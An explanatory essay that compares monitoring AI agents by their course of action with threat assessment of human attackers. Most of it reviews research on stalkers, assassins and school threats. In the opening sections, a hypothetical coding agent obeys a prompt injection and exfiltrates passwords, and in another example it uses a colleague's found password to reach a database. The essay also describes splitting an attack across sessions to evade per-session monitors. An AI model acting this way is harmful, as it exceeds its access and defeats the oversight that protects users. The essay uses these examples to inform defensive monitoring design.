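# Monitoring AI agents by their course of action rather than their inputs: what threat assessment can teach

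## What threat assessment and AI agent monitoring are

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It calls a tool (a command shell, a browser, an email account), reads the result, and acts on it, usually by calling another tool. Anyone who oversees an agent has to choose whether to judge it by its inputs or by where its actions are heading. Input screening checks the text that enters the model, whether from a user, a web page or a tool, before the model acts on it. Following the actions means reading what the agent does at each step and working out where those steps lead.

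People who protect politicians, actors, schools and offices from attackers used to ask what type of person someone was and whether that person had made a threat. Around 1990 they began to follow what people did over time. This practice, called threat assessment, involves judging from a person's conduct and circumstances whether they are moving towards an attack, and managing the case to prevent it. Whether people who oversee AI agents should make the same change depends on how similar the two jobs are.

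### A coding agent at work

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test in a company's billing software fails. The agent lists the files, opens the test, runs it, reads the error message and traces the fault to an outside developer's library. It opens the library's documentation, changes two lines of code, runs the test again and reports that it passes. The job might take forty tool calls. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of every message, tool call and tool result. A session is one continuous run with one context, which is the text available to the model as it works. A monitor is a second system, often another language model, that reads the agent's activity and flags, pauses or blocks it.

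Now suppose someone has planted a paragraph in the library's documentation that tells any AI reading it to collect the passwords on the machine and send them to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if the user had given them. The agent opens a configuration file that holds passwords, copies part of it into a temporary file, compresses that file, and sends it in a web request to an address the project has never used.

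A monitor can look at four things here: the input, a single action, the whole session, or many sessions together.

Input screening looks for the planted paragraph itself. A filter reads the documentation before the agent does. If it recognises the trick, it stops the attack before the agent acts, which is earlier than any other check would. But attackers can evade the filter by rewording the paragraph. An agent can also misbehave when its input is clean. For example, the request and the documentation may both be harmless, but the test needs a database that the agent has no permission to open, so the agent searches the machine for a colleague's password and logs in with it. A filter wouldn't catch this, because there was nothing wrong with the input.

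Checking single actions means comparing each tool call with a rule. This is difficult in the example because every call is ordinary. Coding agents routinely open configuration files, compress files, and make web requests to download libraries. A rule against requests to unfamiliar addresses would have caught the theft, but it would also have flagged many harmless downloads.

The same calls look different when read in order. Opening a password file, copying it and then sending a request to an unfamiliar address does not help to fix a billing test, and this mismatch between the steps and the task is the evidence. Only a monitor that reads the whole session can use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes adding such a monitor for this reason to a model that works unattended for long periods. The session's trajectory contains the user's messages and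 the tool results as well as the calls, so the monitor also reads the agent's inputs. The disadvantage is that it detects problems late. By the time the pattern is visible, the agent has already opened the password file, and the web request will follow within seconds unless the monitor can pause the session.

Someone who knows that a monitor reviews each session separately can spread an attack across several sessions. On Monday, an agent maps where the passwords are. In a new session on Tuesday, it writes a harmless-looking backup script, and in a third on Wednesday, it runs the script. Each session could pass review on its own. To catch the attack, a monitor has to keep records across sessions and link the related ones, which requires storing far more data about what users do.

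### How threat assessment arose

On 18 July 1989 Robert Bardo, a 19-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, shot and killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, 21, at the door of her Los Angeles apartment building. When a court convicted him, the Deseret News (1991) reported that he had been sending her gifts, flowers and rambling letters for two years.

In 1987 he had also gone to the studio where she was taping a television show, carrying a huge teddy bear and a bouquet, and begged to meet her. Security guards removed him and talked him into going home, and one later recalled "something haywire" about him, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Murder Suspect's 'Obsession' Foretold in Studio Visit* (1989). The visit caused little alarm because a couple of lovesick fans showed up every week, and the guard who drove Bardo to his hotel took him for another one, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

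Bardo's later actions look less harmless. He studied celebrity stalkers, and a story about the man who stabbed the actress Theresa Saldana gave him the idea of hiring someone to find Schaeffer. Six weeks before the killing, he took a publicity photograph of her to a Tucson detective agency, said she was an old friend and asked for her current address so that he could send a gift, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Records Led Suspect to Actress-Victim*. According to prosecutors, the Deseret News reported, the search cost $300, Bardo's brother bought the gun for him, and Bardo then took a bus to California and lay in wait near her home. A guard, the detective agency and Bardo's brother each saw part of this, but the Los Angeles police had no unit at the time whose job was to put such information together.

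The Los Angeles Police Department created its Threat Management Unit in July 1990. *Stalking* (Williams, Lane and Zona, 1996) gives the unit's purpose as investigating "long-term, abnormal patterns of threat and harassment" directed at a specific person, so each case concerned a pattern of behaviour rather than a single incident. Detectives could talk to the suspect, seek a restraining order, make an arrest or direct the person towards psychiatric care. A review of the 102 cases the unit opened between January 1991 and June 1992 concluded that aggressive intervention could reduce or stop harassment. The review measured harassment over six months, and it is much harder to know how many attacks the unit prevented.

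The field's other origin is the US Secret Service, which pioneered threat assessment to investigate threats against the president and others it protects. *Threat Assessment in Schools*, by Fein, Vossekuil and colleagues, recounts this history and how the method later passed to schools. During the 1990s the service's researchers studied past attackers, and one of its psychologists and one of its agents helped turn its experience into general guidance for the police. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) starts from the principle that violence is a process as well as an act. It also distinguishes making a threat from posing one. Many people who make threats never pose any danger, and some who pose a grave danger never make a threat, so a police force that waits for threats before investigating will spend its time on people who pose no danger and miss some who do.

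Investigators weigh a case in two stages. They first look for conditions and behaviour consistent with an attack, such as an interest in particular targets, practice with weapons, or following or approaching someone. Then they ask whether the person seems to be moving towards an attack or away from one. The answer can change from month to month, so they keep assessing the person and close the case only when they no longer consider the person a threat.

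### The pathway to violence

The best-known account of that movement is the pathway model of Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston, two threat management consultants. It covers targeted violence, meaning planned violence against a chosen person, group or place. The model has six stages: grievance, ideation, research and planning, preparation, breach, and attack. Calhoun and Weston set them out again in 2022 in *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent*, published in Police Chief Magazine.

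*Threat Assessment Glossary* (Bulling and Scalora, 2013) describes a grievance as a highly personal sense of having been wronged, which can grow into a feeling of mission or a desire for revenge. Relatives and colleagues may hear the person return repeatedly to one injustice, sometimes after the loss of a job, a partner or a home. Bardo, for example, felt betrayed when Schaeffer appeared in a love scene in a film.

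Ideation is the step at which a person comes to think that violence would settle the matter. An observer might hear the person say so, or notice an interest in earlier attackers. Bardo, for example, had visited the New York building where a fan murdered John Lennon. Such signs are weak evidence. The Texas School Safety Center's *School Behavioral Threat Assessment Toolkit* cautions that many people have passing thoughts of violence and most never act on them, so knowing of such thoughts should prompt attention but does not show whether the person will act.

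During research and planning, the person starts to work out how to do it. They watch the target, search for information online, ask about daily routines or test the security around a building. Bardo's visit to the detective agency was part of this stage. The person then prepares by gathering what the plan needs, such as a weapon, equipment or transport, and perhaps by rehearsing. Some people also say goodbye or give away things they treasure. Bardo's signs of preparation were the gun and the bus journey.

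Breach means getting past whatever protects the target, and the attack follows immediately. Schaeffer's building had a security door, but she opened it when Bardo rang the bell. An observer who first becomes suspicious at this stage has only seconds to intervene.

The signs therefore get clearer as the time to act on them runs out. A grievance may be visible for years without meaning much, but by the time a man is at the door with a gun, almost nothing can be done. Threat assessors try to work in the middle of the path, where most of what they see is legal. Calhoun and Weston use target practice as an example. Shooting at a bullseye is a hobby, but shooting at a photograph of the intended victim is a warning sign. The act is the same in both cases, so assessors can distinguish them only by the context and the acts around it.

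Not everyone goes through the stages in order. *Fast Facts*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the path as "not necessarily linear" and notes that people can move along it quickly. When an attack begins is also debatable. Police Chief Magazine's *Mitigating Targeted Violence in Our Communities* quotes the security specialist Gavin de Becker, who asked whether an assassination attempt starts when the gun fires, when the attacker carries it into the arena, when he buys it, or when he first thinks of the killing.

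Practitioners look for conduct along the way that includes approach behaviour and leakage. Approach behaviour brings a person physically closer to a target or tests the target's protection. Bulling and Scalora include failed attempts, so Bardo's trip to the studio counts even though he never got in. Leakage is telling a third party, often a friend or classmate, about an intention to attack, whereas a direct threat is made to the target or the police.

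Warning behaviour is a broader term for an observable change in conduct that experts take as a sign of rising risk. Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed eight types in *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (2012), including leakage, direct threats and movement along the pathway. Fixation is an extreme preoccupation with a person or cause. Signs of identification include researching earlier attackers and collecting weapons. Novel aggression is a new act of violence unrelated to the planned one, and last resort behaviour is mounting desperation in someone who sees no alternative left. The remaining type is the energy burst, which the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services describes as a rise in the frequency or variety of activities related to the target, usually in the days or weeks before an attack, even if each activity is fairly innocuous. This type is closest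 to the problem of the coding agent, because someone who examined the activities one at a time could dismiss them all.

### Locks and metal detectors stayed

Threat assessment practitioners came to rely less on the profile, meaning a description of the type of person who attacks, and on the spoken threat as the trigger for taking a case seriously. Calhoun and Weston write that their reporting criteria concern "behavior, not a profile". Metal detectors, guards and access control remained in use alongside this attention to behaviour.

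Threat assessment is used alongside physical security. The FBI advises workplaces to encourage people to report concerning behaviour in addition to physical security measures, and Fein and colleagues want investigators to find out whether a target can arrange physical protection. The pathway model also depends on barriers, since without security there is nothing to breach. Barriers can prompt revealing behaviour that an open building would not, such as trying a locked door or asking when the guards change shift.

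Input screening is the closest equivalent to a metal detector for AI agents. The comparison is loose, because a metal detector checks a person entering a building, while input screening checks text entering the agent. But the history, if anything, supports keeping input screening and adding a second kind of monitoring after it.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Guards and monitors can both miss real danger or raise false alarms, and four terms help count these mistakes. Suppose a company runs 100 agent sessions in a day, and 4 of them are harmful. Its monitor flags 10 sessions, of which 3 are harmful and 7 are not.

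The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 4 of 100 sessions. Recall is the share of harmful cases that get flagged. The monitor flagged 3 of the 4, so its recall is 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that get flagged, here 7 of 96, or about 7%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, here 3 of 10, or 30%.

The last two figures are easy to confuse because both come from the same seven mistakes. A false positive rate of 7% sounds low, yet seven of the ten alarms are false. This gap widens as harm becomes rarer, and harm is far rarer among the fans a studio guard meets than 4 in 100. At a couple of fans a week, the guard would have met roughly two hundred in the two years between Bardo's visit and the murder. If he had treated each of them as a future killer, he would have been wrong almost every time.

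For this reason Allely (2022), reviewing *The International Handbook of Threat Assessment, Second Edition*, thinks that accurately predicting whether an individual will commit targeted violence is probably impossible, but that prevention is still possible. These views are compatible because a flag in threat assessment only opens an inquiry. Calhoun and Weston accept that a single report may mean nothing on its own, and their range of responses starts with taking no further action for the time being. How many false alarms a programme can tolerate depends on what it does to the people it flags. The same is true of a monitor. Pausing a coding agent so that its user can check it takes a few minutes, while shutting down every flagged session would stop seven legitimate jobs a day at the company.

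## Studies of people who attacked, approached or only threatened

Practitioners of threat assessment believe that attackers usually show warning signs beforehand. Testing this requires counting how often the signs precede an attack and how often they appear in people who never attack. Researchers have done the first count many times, because an attack leaves behind a police file and witnesses. Far fewer have done the second, because there is usually no file on someone who buys a gun and complains about his boss but never attacks anyone.

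### Looking back from attacks

Much of what threat assessment practitioners believe comes from the Exceptional Case Study Project, which the Secret Service psychologist Robert Fein and the agent Bryan Vossekuil carried out in the 1990s. It covered all 83 people known to have attacked, or approached in order to attack, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The president was the target in 25 of the 74 incidents. The team collected whatever court, police, mental health and social service records existed on each person, and interviewed 24 of the 83.

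Fein and Vossekuil (1998), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, reported that none of the 43 people who attacked had first sent the target a direct threat. But about two-thirds of the attackers and near-attackers had said things to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written things in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack. Other people may not have read the diaries in time, so the share that a bystander could have caught was probably lower.

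The 83 people studied in *Assassination in the United States* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1999) had little in common. Their ages ran from 16 to 73, almost half had been to college, and few had been arrested for a violent crime. Many had considered several targets before settling on one, sometimes because another looked too hard to reach. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that in every case the attack was the end of an "understandable, and often discernible, process of thinking and action". This finding did much to turn protectors away from profiles. However, the researchers who discerned this process had the whole file and knew how each case ended.

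The Secret Service and the US Department of Education then applied the same method to schools. Their Safe School Initiative examined 37 attacks by 41 current or recent students between 1974 and 2000. In 81% of the attacks, at least one other person, usually a friend or schoolmate, had known that the attacker was considering or planning it. Only 17% of the attackers had threatened the target directly.

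The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) covers 63 shootings from 2000 to 2013. Active shooters are people who open fire in a public place where police or bystanders can still affect the outcome. Two researchers read each police file and separately answered 104 questions about the shooter's life, then settled their differences with a third. The shooters had shown an average of 4.7 kinds of behaviour that made somebody uneasy, and 35 of the 63 (56%) had leaked an intention to commit violence.

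The Secret Service's first report on workplace violence, released in October 2026, covers the 50 workplace attacks among the 173 attacks in its *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023). Nearly three-quarters of the workplace attackers had shown behaviour of concern, 53% had a history of domestic violence and about two-thirds had faced criminal charges before, according to ABC News' *What perpetrators of workplace violence have in common* (2026). A history of domestic violence or criminal charges could help an assessor decide whom to look at, but it does not change from week to week and cannot show that someone has begun to move towards an attack.

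The highest figure for leakage comes from a study of mass public shootings between 1999 and 2024. For *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026) filed more than 280 public records requests and collected over 154,000 pages. They found that 150 of 175 perpetrators (86%) had leaked, most of them by talking or texting.

| Attacks studied | People studied | Revealed the idea beforehand | Threatened the target |
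|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures, 1949–1996 | 83, of whom 43 attacked | About two-thirds, counting diaries | None of the 43 |
| Schools, 1974–2000 | 41 | Another person knew in 81% of attacks | 17% |
| Active shootings, 2000–2013 | 63 | 56% | 55% of the 40 with a particular target, counting confrontations |
| Mass public shootings, 1999–2024 | 175 | 86% | 43% made an explicit threat, whoever heard it |

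The people who noticed the signs usually knew only part of what was happening. In the FBI's sample, people from an average of three different parts of the shooter's life had noticed something, for example a wife, a friend and a colleague. Most often they spoke to the shooter about it, but in just over half of the cases at least one person who noticed something did nothing. Somebody reported worrying behaviour to the police in 41% of cases, though nobody reported leakage to them. In the later and larger sample, somebody passed on the leakage of 66 of the 175 perpetrators, and the police learned of it for 45 of them. So the police knew about many of these people before they attacked, and a report alone was not enough to stop them.

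### Why the figures for leakage disagree

Schildkraut and colleagues found that 86% of the mass shooters they studied had leaked their plans. This does not show that most mass shootings are preventable if people listen, because leakage was one of the things that could get a shooting into the sample. The researchers identified 370 mass public shootings, with 378 perpetrators, and studied the 171 shootings in which they could document warning behaviour or communications before the attack. If none of the remaining 203 perpetrators leaked, the share among all 378 would be 40%. The true share is probably higher, since some people must have leaked without anyone recording it, but nobody knows by how much. The National Institute of Justice puts leakage at nearly half in a different database that covers half a century of US mass shootings.

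The 86% also depends on a broad definition of leakage. Besides stated intentions to attack, it counts threats, talk of suicide, a fascination with guns and animal abuse. Only 70 of the 175 perpetrators (40%) had referred specifically to a mass shooting. A relative who hears a depressed man talk about guns has much less to go on than one who hears him name a school and a date, but the 86% counts both cases.

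The FBI's sample is also skewed. Silver and colleagues dropped 97 of 160 shootings, either because the police file held too little about the shooter's life or because the shooting looked like a spontaneous reaction, such as a fight that got out of hand. They found some evidence of planning in all 63 remaining cases, which is less surprising given that they had excluded shootings that looked spontaneous. The 63 were also more likely than the other 97 to have taken place at a school or a house of worship. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 had leaked, compared with about half of the adults, so a sample with more school shootings probably has more leakage too.

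Gaps in the records have the opposite effect. Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi's *Data User Guide and Methodology Documentation* (2026) states that coders marked a behaviour as present only if a source confirmed it, as absent only if a source ruled it out, and otherwise as unknown. They recorded that 79 perpetrators left suicide notes, manifestos or similar material and 5 did not, and marked the remaining 91 as unknown. The percentages are therefore minimums for the 175 people in the study, but they still can't be applied to the other 203.

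### What a count among attackers cannot show

All of these studies measure something close to recall. If 56% of active shooters leaked their intent, a programme that heard about every leak would have had a chance to identify 56% of them. Studies of attackers can't show how many other people it would have flagged, because they don't include people who leaked but never attacked anyone.

Silver and colleagues call their study purely descriptive and warn readers not to treat the behaviours as predictors. They did, however, compare two of their figures with those for the general population, and one was higher while the other was lower.

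One was mental illness, which the researchers could confirm had been diagnosed in 16 of the 63 shooters (25%). They could not determine whether another 23 had a diagnosis. By one estimate, 46% of American adults have a diagnosable mental illness at some point in their lives. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because many people with an illness never see a doctor about it. Still, nobody could pick out a shooter on this evidence, although mental health was the most common source of stress the study recorded in the shooters' lives.

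Suicidal thinking was a much better sign, because it was far more common among the shooters than among other people. Thirty of the shooters had thought about or attempted suicide, and about 21 of them, a third of the sample, had done so within a year of the attack. About 4% of American adults seriously think about suicide in a given year. But that 4% is around ten million people. Nearly all of them will never shoot anyone, and they need help with their suicidal thoughts.

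Hindsight also changes how behaviour looks. Silver and colleagues give the example of a worker who has more than the usual friction with a supervisor. A colleague who notices this has no reason to report it, and it looks like a warning sign only after the worker has shot someone. The people who coded these files knew that every case had ended in a shooting. They looked for documented proof that somebody had felt uneasy at the time, which helps, but the police had often gathered it by interviewing friends and relatives after the attack.

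Fein and Vossekuil point out that a quick response to threats may have prevented or deterred many people from attacking. These people would not appear among the 43 attackers. If guards take every threat seriously and intervene, few attackers will have made threats, even if threats are a good sign of danger. The finding that none of the 43 made a threat is therefore weaker evidence against treating threats as a warning sign than it looks. It is still good evidence that guards who wait for threats will miss attackers.

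### Comparing those who approached with those who only wrote

A comparison group deals with some of this. The forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz, Daniel Martell and colleagues published the best-known early example in 1991. Among people who had sent threatening or otherwise inappropriate letters to members of Congress, they compared 43 who later sought a face-to-face encounter and 43 who did not. People who made threats were significantly less likely to seek an encounter, so an office that gave priority to letters containing threats would have paid less attention to the people more likely to seek one.

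The same team also compared letters to Hollywood celebrities from 107 writers who sought an encounter and 107 who did not. In that sample, whether writers made threats was unrelated to whether they sought an encounter. Mario Scalora and colleagues later studied case files of the US Capitol Police, which protects Congress, and again found that people who approached had threatened less often than people who kept their distance.

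These researchers had to study approaches as a substitute for attacks, because attacks on politicians and actors are too rare to form a comparison group. Approach is an imperfect substitute, since most fans who turned up at Schaeffer's studio, unlike Bardo, were harmless. People who threaten a senator and stay at home may also differ from those who make a threat and turn up, and researchers cannot distinguish the two by studying approach alone.

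David James, Reid Meloy and colleagues did a larger study, using police files on 132 people who had sent abnormal communications to the British royal family. Of these, 79 went on to approach. They were more likely than the other 53 to be mentally ill, to have grandiose ideas about themselves, and to have communicated repeatedly and by more than one means. A statistical model combining grandiosity, repeated communication and multiple means of communication had an AUC of 0.82. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here "harmful" only means that the person approached.

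Two of those three ingredients can only come from following a person over time. Someone reading a single letter cannot tell from it that it is the ninth, or that the writer has also started telephoning. This is probably the best support in this literature for watching a course of conduct instead of judging each message separately. The third ingredient, grandiosity, is a trait that a reader might spot in one letter. The 0.82 is likely to be a little high, because a model nearly always does better on the cases it was fitted to than on new ones.

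### Warning behaviours and the TRAP-18

In 2014, Meloy, Jens Hoffmann and colleagues tested the eight warning behaviours by comparing nine German school shooters with 26 students who had alarmed their schools but turned out to have no intention of attacking. Five behaviours were significantly more common among the shooters: movement along the pathway, fixation, identification with earlier attackers, novel aggression and last resort. Leakage and direct threats did not distinguish the shooters from the other students.

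That result is compatible with the high counts of leakage among attackers. Schools usually learn about a student of concern because the student has said something frightening. A comparison group of such students therefore has high rates of leakage and threats too, so neither sign distinguishes them from the shooters. Leakage may be a good reason to open a case but a poor way to judge how serious it is. The other five behaviours are useful for making that judgement once the case is open. However, the study included only nine shooters, so one more or one fewer showing a sign changes its percentage by eleven points, and the exact strength of each sign is unknown.

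Practitioners use a checklist called the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, to assess people who might commit terrorist attacks alone. It consists of the eight warning behaviours, which its developers expect to see close to an attack, and ten longer-term characteristics such as a personal grievance, a justifying ideology, dependence on an online community and a failed career. Assessors use it to organise their judgement and decide which cases to look at first, but it does not produce a probability of attack.

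Much of the early research on the checklist applied it to famous attackers after the event. Across five case studies, including Anders Breivik's attacks in Norway in 2011 and the truck attack on a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, the attackers showed between five and seven of the eight warning behaviours. None of the five had made a direct threat, and only one had shown novel aggression, which was among the signs that distinguished the German school shooters. Evidently, a sign that matters for one kind of attacker may not matter for another.

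High scores among known attackers are unsurprising, because people who had studied attackers wrote the checklist. A 2019 study by Meloy and colleagues is more informative because it compared terrorist attackers with other people who had worried the security services. Only some of the 18 indicators distinguished the two groups, so counting every indicator equally would obscure the useful ones.

Comparisons made from case files are prone to hindsight bias, because raters learn from an unedited file whether the person attacked. A rater who knows the outcome can easily see the same interest as fixation in a shooter's notebook and as a hobby in another student's. To avoid this, researchers would have to cut each file off at a date before the outcome and give it to raters who do not know the case, which is difficult when the case was widely reported.

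Such studies also can't measure precision. Dietz and Martell chose groups of the same size, but in a real mailbag, only a small minority of the writers will seek an encounter.

### Do the stages come in order?

The pathway model would be most useful to an assessor if people moved through its stages in order, because a sign of planning would then mean that preparation comes next. Its users have given up much of that claim. Schildkraut and colleagues, who organised their study around the model, even allow for people who skip stages entirely. This is realistic, but it makes the model very hard to refute, because a case fits whether or not it follows the order.

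Skipping stages of the model seems to be common, at least in the records. Schildkraut and colleagues found some research or planning behaviour, the model's third stage, for 99 of their 175 perpetrators. The other 76 had no documented trace of it, even though the sample was chosen for its warning signs. Silver and colleagues could not identify a grievance, the first stage, for 13 of their 63 shooters, though all 13 had shown at least two kinds of worrying behaviour and had planned the attack.

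Preparation varies just as much. Of the shooters the FBI studied, 25 had legally bought a gun for the attack, while 22 already had one and did not seem to have acquired it for that purpose. In the larger study, the time between getting a gun and using it ranged from one day to 12,207 days (more than 33 years). A gun purchase in the 1980s was not a step towards a shooting in the 2010s. Someone who has owned a rifle for years doesn't need to buy one, so there is no purchase for a gun shop, a bank or a brother to notice.

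Only nine of the shooters in the FBI's sample (14%) showed approach behaviour, counting both approaches to the target and surveillance, though it ought to be the clearest warning. The number is low because 46 of the 63 shooters already had a connection to the place they attacked, often a current or former workplace or school, and could study it by turning up. Shooters with no such connection were significantly more likely to watch or research the site beforehand. Bardo had to pay a detective agency to find Schaeffer's address, which a man who shoots his colleagues at work has no need to do. A coding agent with broad access to a company's machines is in the same position as the colleague, so a monitor that looks for scouting may find none.

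The time available also varies enormously. Schildkraut and colleagues give an average of about ten months from the first sign of planning to the attack, with a range from the same day to more than nine years, but they could work this out for only 63 perpetrators. In the FBI's sample, 26 of the 34 shooters whose planning could be dated had spent at least a week on it. Four had both planned and prepared in under 24 hours. The man who shot four American servicemen at Frankfurt airport in 2011, killing two, had been absorbing extremist ideas since he was about 16 or 17, but went from planning to attack in a day or two. His fixation and his identification with a cause were visible for far longer than any later step on the pathway. In cases like this, a programme that reacts only to planning would have almost no time to act. Reacting to extremist beliefs would give it years, but would also make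 suspects of a vast number of harmless people.

These studies can't be used to determine what share of attackers went through the stages in order, because that would require a date for every behaviour, and the coders mostly recorded only whether each behaviour occurred. Investigators can reconstruct the order in single cases, but this takes lengthy work after the fact.

The evidence on whether escalation predicts better than a single sign is thin. The average perpetrator in the mass shooting study had shown 6.6 kinds of concerning behaviour, which Schildkraut and colleagues sensibly take as a reason to look at accumulation instead of isolated signs. But the list includes poor sleep, social isolation, alcohol abuse and sadness, so a person who was getting divorced, drinking heavily and failing at work might also show several of these signs. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how unusual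 6.6 is. The royal family study does have a comparison group, and repeated contact by several means distinguished those who approached. This supports tracking how much a person does and how it changes, but does not show that the changes have to come in any particular order.

### Hunters and howlers

Frederick Calhoun, who co-developed the pathway model, gave the field its best-known way of talking about threats. His *Hunters and Howlers* (1998) examined threats and violence against federal judicial officials in the United States from 1789 to 1993. Hunters set out to commit violence, so they follow the target, get a weapon and look for a way in. Howlers write or telephone to frighten people, and go no further. Calhoun and Weston later built much of their advice around the distinction between hunters and howlers, which is close to the one between posing a threat and making one.

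For public figures, most of the evidence suggests that the people who make threats are usually not the people who attack. None of the 43 attackers in the Exceptional Case Study Project had threatened the target directly, and people who threatened members of Congress were less likely to approach them. Silver and colleagues mention a plausible reason, which is that a written threat tends to bring more police and more barriers, and a person planning an attack wants to avoid both. The main doubt, raised by Fein and Vossekuil, is that some people who seem only to have made threats might have attacked if a detective had not visited them in time.

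The distinction is much weaker when attacker and victim know each other. In the FBI's study, 22 of the 40 shooters with a particular target had threatened or confronted that target first, 21 of them in person. These shooters mostly attacked people and places from their own lives. Calhoun and Weston accept this and call it the intimacy effect, meaning that the closer the relationship, the more seriously one should take a threat. For example, a husband telling his wife that he will kill her warrants more concern than a stranger writing the same words to a judge.

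The categories also describe behaviour so far and cannot guarantee how someone will behave later. One of the few studies to follow people forward from a threat, rather than look back from an attack, was published in 2008 by Lisa Warren, Paul Mullen and colleagues. They followed 613 people convicted in the Australian state of Victoria of threatening to kill someone. Within ten years 44% had a further conviction for violence, and 19 people had committed homicide. The researchers counted violence against anyone, so the figures do not show that people carried out their threats. The sample was also limited to people with a criminal conviction for a threat, most of whom probably knew their victims. Still, an assessor who had classed them all as howlers would have been badly wrong.

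## Threat assessment and behaviour detection in practice

American schools provide most of the evidence on how institutions respond to people whose conduct they notice, and they assess far more people than any police unit does. In 2013, Virginia became the first state to require threat assessment in its public schools. Diliberti, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management in K–12 Public Schools*, found that by January 2025 nearly every public school in the country had a threat assessment team or something similar.

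### A trial in forty schools

The most researched method is the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines, which the psychologist Dewey Cornell and his team at the University of Virginia began developing in 2001. They intended it to replace zero tolerance, under which a school removes any student who makes a threat, regardless of intent. Under the guidelines, a school administrator, a police officer and a counsellor or psychologist work through a seven-step decision tree, though the administrator can settle a minor case alone.

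The team's main task is to work out what the threat meant. Cornell and Lovegrove (2012), in *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions*, give the example of a student who says "I'm gonna kill you". The remark could be a joke, an outburst, a threat to start a fight or, rarely, part of a plan to kill. The team calls a threat transient if it poses no serious danger and substantive if it does. For a substantive threat, the team carries out a longer assessment and takes steps to protect the possible victim. In both cases it tries to resolve the conflict that prompted the threat.

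Cornell, Korrie Allen and Xitao Fan published a randomised trial of the guidelines in 2012. They randomly assigned 20 of a school district's 40 schools to get the training at once and the other 20 to wait a year. Over that year the schools identified 201 students who had made threats, split almost evenly between the two groups. The trained schools gave counselling to 56% of their students who had made threats, compared with 25% in the untrained schools, and met the parents of 75%, compared with 55%. They gave long suspensions to 25%, compared with 49%, and moved 4% to alternative schools, compared with 20%.

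Cornell and Lovegrove describe students in the trained schools as about one-third as likely to receive a long suspension. That figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of students suspended divided by the number not suspended. The share of students suspended fell by about half, which is a large effect for a short training course.

The trial did not show whether the guidelines prevent violence. Only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats, so the researchers did not compare how often students in the two groups did so. The training taught staff to counsel more and suspend less, and they did both in the trial.

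### How often students carried out their threats

Florida required threat assessment teams in all its public schools after the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, and used Cornell's guidelines from 2019 to 2023. *Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, 2024) draws on records of 23,135 assessments from the 2021–22 school year. The teams judged 18% of the cases to be substantive threats, 64% transient threats and 18% no threat.

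The share of students who tried to carry out their threats varies widely between studies:

| Sample | Threats studied | Attempted | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia field test, 35 schools | 188 | Not reported | None found |
| Virginia, 339 schools | 844 | 2.5% | Not reported |
| Florida, 2020–21 | 621 | 17% | 6% |
| Florida, 2021–22 | 14,365 | 12% | 6% |

Some of this variation comes from how researchers learned the outcome. In the field test, they interviewed school principals, according to the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research*. In Florida, many records were incomplete. The University of Virginia (2022) had outcomes for 621 of the 1,102 cases in the first year, and the University of Virginia (2023) for 14,365 of the 23,135 in the second. Nobody knows whether the missing cases turned out better or worse than the recorded ones.

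The studies include threats to hit someone, so an attempt is also much less serious than the word suggests. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of outcomes in schools, describes a study of 166 schools in five states where students attempted violence in 234 cases. They carried out 177 of these attacks, seven of which caused a serious injury. The figures therefore mostly reflect ordinary school violence and are weak evidence about shootings.

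Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Student attacks following a school threat assessment*, examined 14,126 Florida cases, of which 1,533 led to an attack. Roughly a third of the students whose threats the teams had classified as substantive attacked, compared with 7% of those whose threats were classified as transient, so the teams' classification helped predict attacks.

But transient threats were far more common. If the cases in this study fell into the categories in the same proportions as Florida's cases overall, transient threats accounted for about four in ten of the attacks. As an alarm, the "substantive" label would then have a recall of only a little over half and a precision of about a third. The true precision may be higher, because teams intervene with the students they consider dangerous, and a correct alarm looks false if the intervention prevents an attack.

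The classification also depends on who makes it. Raters given 148 written cases from Virginia agreed in 70% of them on whether the threat was transient or substantive, so a student could easily receive a different label at another school.

Daviess describes a case in which a low rating went unrevised. In 2013, a Colorado high school student whom a team had assessed as a low-level risk killed another student and himself. He had a significant history of threatening behaviour, but the team had not considered all the available information, and its safety plan did not include enough follow-up. Daviess recommends reassessing even transient cases when new information arrives.

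### Suspensions and unequal referrals

The effect on suspensions is less certain outside the trial. Cornell and Lovegrove compared 971 Virginia schools that used the guidelines with 824 that did not. After adjusting for other differences, they found 19% fewer long suspensions in the schools that used the guidelines. However, these schools had chosen to adopt them, so they may already have been less inclined to suspend students. A 2025 survey of 121 Californian high schools, which Daviess cites, found that greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions.

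Most of the favourable evidence also comes from the people who developed the method. The Learning Policy Institute's *Keeping Schools Safe?* notes that the large majority of studies concern Cornell's model and that researchers at his university conducted them. Maeng's report discloses that Cornell has a financial interest in the training. The findings may still be right, but few outsiders have checked them. Many schools also do something different from what the researchers studied. Diliberti and colleagues found that most schools were developing their own models, about half lacked formal policies or standard procedures, and fewer than half trained their teams every year.

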